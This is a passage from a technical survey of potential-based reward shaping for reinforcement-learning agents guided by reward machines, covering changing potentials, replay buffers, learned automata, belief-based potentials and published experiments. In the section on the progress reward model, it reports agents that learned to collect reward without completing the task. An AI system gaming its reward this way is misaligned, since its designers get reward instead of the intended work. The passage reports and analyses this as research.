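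A learner's Q-table takes time to reflect a change in potential. Suppose two actions in the coffee-held state are worth 0.8 and 0.7 in task reward. With a potential of 1, their shaped values are −0.2 and −0.3. When the potential rises to 2, the correct values become −1.2 and −1.3. If the learner has updated only the better action, its table contains −1.2 and −0.3, and it prefers the worse action until it has tried that one again. Devlin and Kudenko show that, because of this effect, no initial Q-table can reproduce the behaviour of a learner with changing potentials. For a single agent under the usual convergence conditions, the difference affects only exploration. A tabular learner can remove the delay by subtracting the change in potential from every entry for that automaton state.

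If the potential never settles, the values in the table can at best fluctuate around those based on an average potential. They still rank the actions correctly if the changes in potential are unrelated to what the agent does. But if the potential tends to be above its average when the agent arrives by a particular action, the estimate for that action stays too high.

Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 theorem to keep improving their learned potential throughout training. The theorem does not cover the adaptive distances of Kwon and colleagues, which also change during training, because their rewards are not potential differences. It also does not cover potentials that depend on the action as well as the time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites the failed conversion of arbitrary bonuses, described in the previous section, as a case where such potentials can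 alter the optimal policy.

### Replay buffers

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples. If the buffer stores shaped rewards, it can mix rewards computed from different versions of the potential. Suppose the potential of the coffee-held state rises from 1 to 3 during training. The buffer contains early steps on which the agent waited with coffee, with a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and late steps on which it delivered the coffee, with a shaping reward of −3. Based on these samples, waiting forever has a value of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1 and delivering has a value of 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent learns to keep the coffee. If either potential were used throughout, delivering would be better than waiting by 1.

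The buffer should therefore store the task reward and the automaton states, and the program should compute the shaping term from the current potentials each time it samples a step. This resembles the mistake in the two-step example, but a one-step replay learner does not add up the rewards of a run. Instead, the γΦ(u') in a sampled reward has to cancel the −Φ(u') in the learner's own estimate for the next state, so both should reflect the current potential. The whole buffer then describes one shaped problem with a fixed potential, to which the 1999 theorem applies. This rule rests on the Bellman equation, because Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not deal with replay. The network's estimates still need time to adjust after each revision.

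### Automata that the agent learns

In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) describe ISA, a method in which the agent learns the automaton while it learns the task. The agent observes events, such as reaching a coffee machine, and whether it has succeeded or failed, but does not know which sequence of events the task requires.

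ISA starts with a starting state, an accepting state and a failure state, with no edges between them. It then compares the sequence of events in each episode, called a trace, with the current automaton. A trace contradicts the automaton in any of three cases:

- The agent completes the task, but the automaton is not in the accepting state.
- The agent fails, but the automaton is not in the failure state.
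- The automaton reaches one of these two states while the task is still going on.

ISA then ends the episode, adds the trace to its examples and searches for the automaton that fits all of them with the fewest states. To save time, it learns its first automaton only after the agent has succeeded once.

After each relearning, the program computes new potentials as |U| − d(u). Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also reset all the Q-values in QRM, which, like CRM, uses each step to update the Q-values for every automaton state. They also test a hierarchical learner with a separate policy for each subgoal. It keeps those policies and resets only the values it uses to choose between them. In one run, after the method learned an automaton around episode 300, the hierarchical learner recovered quickly, while QRM needed more episodes. Shaping can help QRM recover because the new potentials are available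 immediately.

The 2012 theorem covers a new potential on the same automaton states, but not a new set of states. The state u1 might mean "has coffee" in the old automaton and "has mail" in the new one. The product MDP then has different states and transitions, and the old Q-values no longer refer to the right situations. From then on, shaping preserves the optimal policies of the new product MDP, but the guarantee does not cover how they compare with those of the old one.

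The guarantee is therefore most useful once relearning has stopped. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that relearning stops after finitely many rounds if the search space contains the correct automaton. The proof relies only on the search space being finite, so it gives no practical limit on the number of rounds.

With the potential |U| − d(u), adding a state to the automaton raises the potential of every existing state by 1 if its distance stays the same. This is harmless if the program resets its Q-values, but if it keeps those of states it considers unchanged, they will all be too high by 1. The potential −d(u) avoids this shift.

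Relearning the automaton makes the old automaton states in a replay buffer meaningless, so the buffer should store events. QRM can then compute the next state and the reward for every possible current state of the new automaton, but an ordinary learner has to run the new automaton from the start of the episode to find which state the agent was in.

### What shaping did for agents with learned automata

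Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested QRM with and without shaping in three environments, with 20 runs for each setting.

| Environment | Learner | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid of 9 × 12 cells, 50 random layouts | Q-table | Faster convergence |
| Crafting grid of 39 × 39 cells, 100 random layouts | Q-table | Slower start, then earlier success |
| Box of moving coloured balls | Deep Q-network | Barely any difference |

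In the office, shaping also helped the agent find contradicting traces sooner. Relearning became less frequent late in training, so the agent had more episodes to learn from after the last reset.

Potentials based on the longest path to acceptance worked better there than those based on the shortest path, except in a task with only one path. Some layouts place coffee and the office in the same cell, which adds the direct edge from the start to acceptance discussed earlier. With that edge, only the longest-path potential rises when the agent picks up coffee.

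For the crafting grid, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that shaping makes the agent explore more, which takes longer in a large area. This fits the earlier point that large positive potentials act like optimistic initial Q-values. For the moving balls, they suggest that the random starting positions make shaped and unshaped agents explore similarly.

Part of the improvement in the office may come from a large penalty for breaking decorations, in addition to the progress signal. The published formula does not set final potentials to 0, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues replace an infinite distance with a large number such as 10^6. Breaking a decoration therefore brings an enormous penalty, and no later shaping reward offsets it because the episode ends there. If every move succeeds, the penalty does not change the best policy, since the agent can avoid decorations with certainty. But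 the agent can learn from the penalty to avoid them, which it cannot do from the sparse reward. The other two environments have no failure states, and shaping helped less clearly in both.

### When the automaton is wrong

Until ISA finds the correct automaton, the agent trains with a wrong one. Potentials from a wrong automaton can slow learning, but they do not change the optimal policy. The task reward is the greater risk, because QRM gives a reward of 1 when the automaton enters its accepting state, even if the agent has not completed the task.

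Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an office layout in which the agent always passes the coffee machine on its way to the office. The smallest automaton that fits the traces has a single edge to acceptance, for reaching the office. This automaton is good enough for that layout, but in a different one it would reward an agent for arriving without coffee, and shaping would preserve this wrong optimum. ISA therefore trains on many layouts at once, so that the missing condition shows up in some traces.

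A wrong automaton cannot corrupt a reward that comes directly from the environment. However, if the automaton has no state for "has coffee", the agent may be unable to represent a good policy, with or without shaping.

### Beliefs over automaton states

With noisy sensors, even a correct automaton does not tell the agent how far it has got. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* and its extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, present a method called Prob-IRM for this case. The agent maintains a belief b, which assigns a probability b(u) to each automaton state. The potential of a belief is the weighted average

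Φ(b) = Σ b(u) Φ(u)

and the shaping term is γΦ(b') − Φ(b). Eck and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar potential for agents that are unsure of the environment state.

The extended version gives an example of a belief update. The office has 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there is none. If it detects coffee, Bayes' rule gives

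0.99 × 2/108 / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

The probability is this low because cells without coffee are so common that they produce many false alarms. An agent that was almost certain it had no coffee now believes with probability 0.65 that it has some.

Suppose the potential is 2 without coffee and 3 with it, and γ = 0.9. The potential of the belief rises from 2 to 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3 = 2.65, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × 2.65 − 2 = 0.385. This is the belief-weighted average of the rewards the agent would get if it were certain of a pickup (0.7) or certain of a false alarm (−0.2).

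### Where invariance holds with noisy labels

The theorem applies to the decision process whose states are pairs (s, b) of environment state and belief. Φ(b) is an ordinary potential in this process if the next belief depends only on the current pair, the action and fresh sensor noise. Shaping therefore preserves the policies that are optimal for the reward in this process.

That reward may differ from the real one, because Prob-IRM also computes the task reward from the belief. In the extended version, the agent receives the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. If it enters the office with a 0.65 belief that it has coffee, and the office sensor is reliable, it receives 0.65 even if it has no coffee. This reward is correct on average only if the beliefs are calibrated, meaning that the agent has coffee in 65% of such cases.

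The sensor model in the example does not ensure this, because it uses the same prior for every cell. An agent that stays away from both coffee machines still gets a false alarm about once in 100 steps. After 100 steps, its average belief that it has coffee is about 0.49. Shaping does not cause or correct this error.

If the environment gives the true task reward instead, the guarantee extends to the real task, even if the agent's beliefs are inaccurate. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the telescoping proof to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. A belief also depends on past actions and sensor readings, but the terms still cancel because the agent knows the belief when it chooses its next action. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting belief by the same amount.

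In the extended version, an episode ends when the agent assigns a combined probability of at least 0.5 to the accepting and failure states. Even if these states have potential 0, the other states in the belief can make its overall potential positive, so the program has to set the potential of the whole belief to 0 at that point.

Both papers calculate a shaping reward that breaks this rule. The agent is first certain that it is in the starting state, which has a potential of 3, and then believes it is equally likely to be in the coffee-held state (potential 3) or the accepting state (potential 4). With γ = 0.9, the published shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. Under the extended version's stopping rule, the episode ends on this step, so the shaping reward should be −3.

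The papers also give the failure state a potential of −∞. If a program replaces this with −1,000,000, a belief that assigns probability 0.0001 to the failure state lowers the average potential by 100. A noisy decoration sensor can therefore produce shaping rewards far larger than the task reward.

### Experiments with noisy labels

Both papers compare Prob-IRM with and without shaping on the coffee task. The 2024 experiments used Q-tables and noisy sensors for coffee, office and decorations. With shaping, agents needed substantially fewer episodes to reach high performance and ended with better policies. The benefit grew with the amount of noise.

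According to the paper, intermediate rewards improve the Q-values sooner and help expose a wrong reward machine. An agent trained with shaping tries to follow the machine's stages, so it is more likely to produce traces that contradict the machine. This matters because Prob-IRM, like ISA with QRM, discards the learned policy whenever it replaces the machine.

The 2026 experiments replaced the Q-tables with PPO, an algorithm that trains a neural-network policy, and gave the network the full belief. With the Q-tables, beliefs had to be truncated to a fixed number of decimals so that different beliefs could share an entry. Shaping again sped up learning, but it raised the final returns only slightly, and its benefit hardly changed with the noise level. One round of learning the machine was enough in every case. The paper suggests that the agents no longer needed shaping to find informative traces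 because they collected more of them before learning the first machine.

It attributes the faster learning to rewards for partial completion. But in the reward machine that both papers print for the coffee task, the potential is 3 with or without coffee, so picking up coffee earns the same shaping reward as waiting. The explanation can hold only if the learned machines lacked the direct edge from the start state to the accepting state. Otherwise the benefit must have come from something else, such as the penalty for waiting or the potentials of the final states. The 2024 comparison is especially hard to interpret because failure had a task reward of 0 and the published potentials add a large penalty for it. In the 2026 experiments, failure already had a task reward of −1.

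### What to check in each case

- If the potentials change during training, record the potential used at every visit and apply the telescoping check to an episode that contains a revision, using the recorded values.
- If the learner uses a replay buffer, revise a potential and then sample an old self-loop step. Its shaping reward should be (γ − 1)Φ(u) with the new potential.
- If the agent learns the automaton, compare the automaton's verdict with the environment's at the end of every episode, including episodes in layouts that it did not train on. Count how many episodes remain after the last relearning, since only those train the final policy.
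- If the agent holds a belief, compute the potential from the same belief that the policy receives, without rounding one and not the other. In a simulator that reveals the true automaton state, group the steps by belief and check how often the belief is right. If the beliefs are badly calibrated, take the task reward from the environment where possible.

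## Measured effects of automaton potentials on learning

The theorem establishes which policies are optimal, but only experiments can show whether shaping speeds up learning. The gains with PROST came from a planner that had access to the transition probabilities. The first tests with learning agents appeared in *LTL and Beyond* in 2019, and Toro Icarte and colleagues later extended them. Both papers use value-iteration potentials with the negative sign, Φ = −v, a γ of 0.9, and an agent that explores by taking a random action 10% of the time.

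### Grid worlds and moving balls

Camacho and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP with QRM, which updates the Q-values of every automaton state after each step, and with QRM plus shaping. The agents practised several tasks in rotation, one per episode, and received a reward of 1 for completing each. They trained in three environments:

- the office grid, with four tasks and 20,000 training steps
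- a grid inspired by Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory, and 600,000 steps
- Water World, a box of moving coloured balls, with ten tasks such as touching a red ball and then a green one, and 2 million steps.

The learners used tables in the two grids and neural networks in Water World. Shaping significantly improved QRM in both grids but did not help in Water World, which Camacho and colleagues call counter-intuitive. They did not test shaping with ordinary Q-learning, so the gains might have depended on QRM.

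Toro Icarte and colleagues filled this gap by testing three learners with and without shaping: ordinary Q-learning, CRM (which replays each step from every automaton state), and the hierarchical learner with a separate policy for each stage. In Water World, all three used deep Q-networks. The table combines the multitask results of the two papers.

| Environment | Learner | Runs | Effect of shaping |
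|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid (2019) | QRM | 30 | Better |
| Minecraft-like grid (2019) | QRM | 30 | Better |
| Water World (2019) | QRM | 30 | No benefit |
| Office grid (later paper) | Q-learning, CRM | 60 | Better |
| Office grid (later paper) | Hierarchical | 60 | Worse |
| Minecraft-like grid (later paper) | Q-learning, CRM | 10 maps, 6 runs each | Better |
| Minecraft-like grid (later paper) | Hierarchical | 10 maps, 6 runs each | No benefit |
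| Water World (later paper) | All three | 10 maps, 2 runs each | Worse |

Both papers show these results as learning curves, without giving effect sizes. In the grids, replaying experience mattered more than shaping. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless in the Minecraft-like grid, where CRM learned good policies even without shaping.

The paper concludes that shaping helps in discrete domains but not in continuous ones. The evidence for continuous domains comes from Water World. The value-iteration method does not apply to the paper's running-robot tasks because they do not use simple reward machines.

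### The hierarchical learner

Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why shaping made the hierarchical learner worse. In further experiments, shaping helped slightly with some combinations of the initial Q-values and the bonus for finishing a stage, but hurt performance with most.

One possible cause is that the stage policies may receive the shaping term as well as the bonus. The policy for fetching coffee has its own short episode, which ends in the coffee-held state at a potential of −1. Because this potential is not zero, the shaping terms do not cancel within the episode.

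With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee on step k would return 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1). Never fetching it, or breaking a decoration on the first step, would return 0.9. Without shaping, fetching the coffee returns 0.9^(k−1) and the other two outcomes return 0. If the coffee is eight steps away, shaping cuts the advantage of fetching it from 0.48 to 0.05. Fetching it is still best, but the learner needs much more precise estimates to learn this. A larger bonus would reduce the problem, which fits the finding that the effect of shaping depended on the bonus. This explanation is an inference from the published settings, and Toro Icarte and colleagues do not test it.

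### Robot manipulation

Deep Q-learning benefited from automaton potentials in robotics. In the 2020 experiments described earlier, a simulated arm learned faster with a shaped reward, and faster still when it also received the automaton state. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained four versions of a deep Q-network on camera images: one with shaping alone, one with the automaton state alone, one with both, and one with neither. All four also learned from a buffer of 1,000 demonstration steps.

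The potential is again γ^d, where d is the distance to the goal. This paper gives the goal a potential of 1 and omits the separate task reward. The leftover potential then acts as a reward of γ for finishing, so the rewards match those of the rescaled task in the 2020 paper.

In the longest task, the arm had to place three coloured blocks in their designated bins. With both shaping and access to the automaton state u, the agent needed 2,000 batches of training to reach a good policy. With shaping alone, it needed 10,000 batches to reach an acceptable success rate, and with u alone, it did not learn a good policy. The first and last versions differed only in shaping, so an agent that could see u needed shaping to succeed in this task.

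Shaping alone was less reliable when the arm had to stack one red block on another. The table shows the highest Q-value for picking and for placing in one episode of this task, with γ = 0.7.

| | Pick, both blocks on table | Place, both blocks on table | Pick, one block in hand | Place, one block in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | 0 | −0.147 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Shaping and automaton state | −0.021 | −0.152 | −0.355 | −0.061 |
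| Shaping only | −0.073 | −0.090 | −0.150 | −0.112 |

The agent should pick when both blocks are on the table and place when it holds one. With shaping alone, the right action leads by only 0.017 in the first case and 0.038 in the second, so small errors can reverse the choice. Adding the automaton state to shaping increases the leads to 0.131 and 0.294.

Camacho and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. This potential makes the optimal Q-value 0 in every state, which is meant to stabilise training, but it also gives every correct demonstration step a target of 0, whether it is a pick or a place. The network therefore learns to predict 0 on red pixels for both actions, which makes them hard to tell apart. The network can learn only from failed attempts that the right action depends on how many blocks are on the table, and the buffer contains few relevant failures.

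They tested this explanation by making the stage of the task easier to see. When the blocks differed in size, the agent with shaping alone learned to stack them. When the blocks changed colour as soon as the gripper held one, it learned as well as the agent that received the automaton state. A difference in colour between the two blocks helped less. It is hard to predict which visual differences a network will detect, and this is another reason to give it the automaton state directly.

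### Later comparisons with neural networks

Several later studies found that shaping also helped agents that use neural networks. In the 2026 experiments with noisy labels, shaping sped up learning for agents trained with PPO. In a grid world, Parac and Ardon's agents learned faster with value-iteration potentials than with the sparse reward.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) rewards the agent with a potential difference based on a progress estimate, and compares this with a variant that uses the estimate itself as the reward. With the variant, the success rate rose and then fell, while the total reward per episode kept increasing. The agent had found ways to collect reward without completing the task, as with the reward for holding coffee. The potential comes from a progress function, not an automaton, so the comparison supports using potential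 differences but does not measure how useful automaton states are.

Another variant kept the subtask information but replaced the progress reward with an "oracle" reward, and it performed significantly worse. As in the three-block task, information about the stages was not enough without a reward that guided the agent through them.

### A safety automaton

Potentials made learning worse in *RECREG*, even though the learners in this test were tabular. In this safe-learning method, the automaton's accepting states mark violations of a safety rule. A backup policy learns to avoid violations and takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that seems too risky.

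The backup policy minimises a cost, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Shaping changes this cost to

C' = C + γv(u') − v(u)

Value iteration with a discount factor γ' below γ makes v higher in states closer to a violation. Adding the shaping term based on v to a cost is equivalent to adding one with Φ = −v to a reward. Φ therefore has the same sign as in the 2019 experiments, but acceptance is now the outcome to avoid. Since γ' is below γ, each automaton transition towards a violation, except the last, adds a positive cost.

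The test used a 15 × 15 grid in which one move in ten slips and each coloured cell gives a reward of 1. The automaton has 22 states, so the product MDP has 4,950 states. The comparison included a second potential, the length of the shortest path from each automaton state back to the starting state. The paper calls this "cycle-based" shaping, after CyclER, but it uses the potential formula above rather than CyclER's once-per-edge rewards.

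| Learner | Value-iteration potential | Distance back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| *RECREG*, without a model of the environment | Slightly unstable, with a suboptimal final policy | More stable, with an optimal final policy |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations | Collapsed to a safe policy that earned no reward | Better safety and higher reward |

The paper gives these results as curves. Its appendix reports that the cycle-based potential improved both safety and reward with the second learner, although a garbled sentence just before this could suggest that both potentials failed.

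The structure of the automaton may explain the difference if the experiment used the rule with a deadline. Under that rule, after stepping on a cell marked B, the agent must reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The paper's description of the environment gives this rule 22 states, but the paper is inconsistent about which rule has that many. The shortest path to a violation is to let the time run out. A value-iteration potential based on that path rises on every step, whether or not the agent has reached M, so it does not credit the agent for starting to meet the rule. The distance back to the start falls when the agent reaches M and again when it stays there.

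### Tables and neural networks

Shaping has had mixed results with both tabular learners and neural networks. The two early papers suggest that it works with tables and fails with neural networks, but it later helped neural networks in the robotics and noisy-label experiments and harmed tabular learners in *RECREG* and the hierarchical office experiments. In both early papers, the text reports shaping results with neural networks only for Water World, so the effect of the network cannot be separated from that of the environment. Training a neural network on the office grid with the same potentials would test the network's effect more directly.

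Shaping can still be less effective with a network, because the network has to learn the offset that shaping adds to every Q-value. In a Water World task with three balls, value iteration gives the starting state a value of 0.81. If the agent takes about 20 steps to reach each ball, it finishes on step 60, and the unshaped value at the start is about 0.9^59, or 0.002. With Φ = −v, the network has to learn a value of 0.812, of which only 0.002 depends on how well the agent does the task. The optimal values in the robotics experiments were 0, so the network had no offset to learn.

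Müller and Kudenko's experiment, which added a constant to every potential, shows that offsets can affect learning, but it does not show that the offset caused the Water World result.

The offset might also explain why shaping made no difference in Water World in 2019 but hurt in the later paper. QRM used a separate network for each automaton state, and each network can learn its offset as a single constant. In the later multitask experiment, each learner had one network for all the tasks, which had to produce different offsets for different automaton states. The experiments also differed in network size and replay method, so this remains a hypothesis.

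### Potentials that stay constant within a stage

The length of the stages may also matter, because an automaton potential gives the agent no direction within a stage. In Water World, the agent may have to steer for many steps before it touches the right ball. In the block tasks, a single correct pick or place changes the automaton state, so the agent gets informative feedback on every action. The results fit the idea that shaping helps most when stages are short, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

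Attempts to add information within a stage have had mixed results. Levina and colleagues' distance-based rewards sped up learning but were not potential-based. Parac and Ardon's image-based potentials lowered the success rate more often than they raised it. Potentials that are constant within a stage may therefore limit how much shaping can help, but an inaccurate estimate within the stage can be worse than no estimate.

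### The sign and size of the rewards

With Φ = −v, the immediate rewards can favor moving away from the goal. The table shows the total reward per step for a Water World task in which the agent must touch red, green and blue in that order and fails if it touches any other ball.

| Next ball required | No ball touched | Correct ball | Wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.081 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Green | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 |
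| Blue | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

Until the last ball, the correct touch gives the lowest reward and the wrong touch gives the highest. The optimal policy still completes the task, but a network whose outputs start near 0 has to learn from later rewards that completing the task is optimal. In the tabular experiments, the initial Q-values of 2 probably made the negative sign useful, as explained earlier.

Only two of the ten Water World tasks have such a failure condition, so the reward for failing cannot explain the whole result. The sign of the potential doesn't fully explain it either, since Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used positive distance-based potentials in a similar environment with moving balls, and shaping made barely any difference. Neither early paper reports a comparison between Φ = −v and Φ = +v, which would show how much of the harm comes from the sign.

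### Mistakes in the implementation

A shaping scheme can also fail because the code breaks a condition of the theorem. In *RECREG*, the discounting may break such a condition. The backup policy uses "eventual discounting", which gives a violation the same penalty whether it happens early or late. The steps before a violation are therefore undiscounted, but the shaping formula contains γ.

If the code follows both definitions, the shaping terms do not cancel. Each step in a state with value v(u) leaves a cost of −(1 − γ)v(u), which rewards the backup policy for spending time in high-value states close to a violation. With γ = 0.95 and v(u) = 1, 20 steps would offset the cost of one violation. The paper lists a cost coefficient of 10 for the backup policy. If that coefficient multiplies only the violation cost, offsetting one violation would take 200 steps, which still fits within a 250-step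 episode.

This mismatch alone cannot explain why one potential helped learning and the other hurt it, because both use the same formula. The cycle-based potential also assigns an infinite value to violating states, which the code must replace with a finite number. The size of that number could affect learning as much as the potentials of the other states.

The code for the early experiments may contain a mistake, but this is unconfirmed. Both teams published their code, so others can apply the telescoping check to a recorded Water World episode and then repeat the training with the sign reversed.
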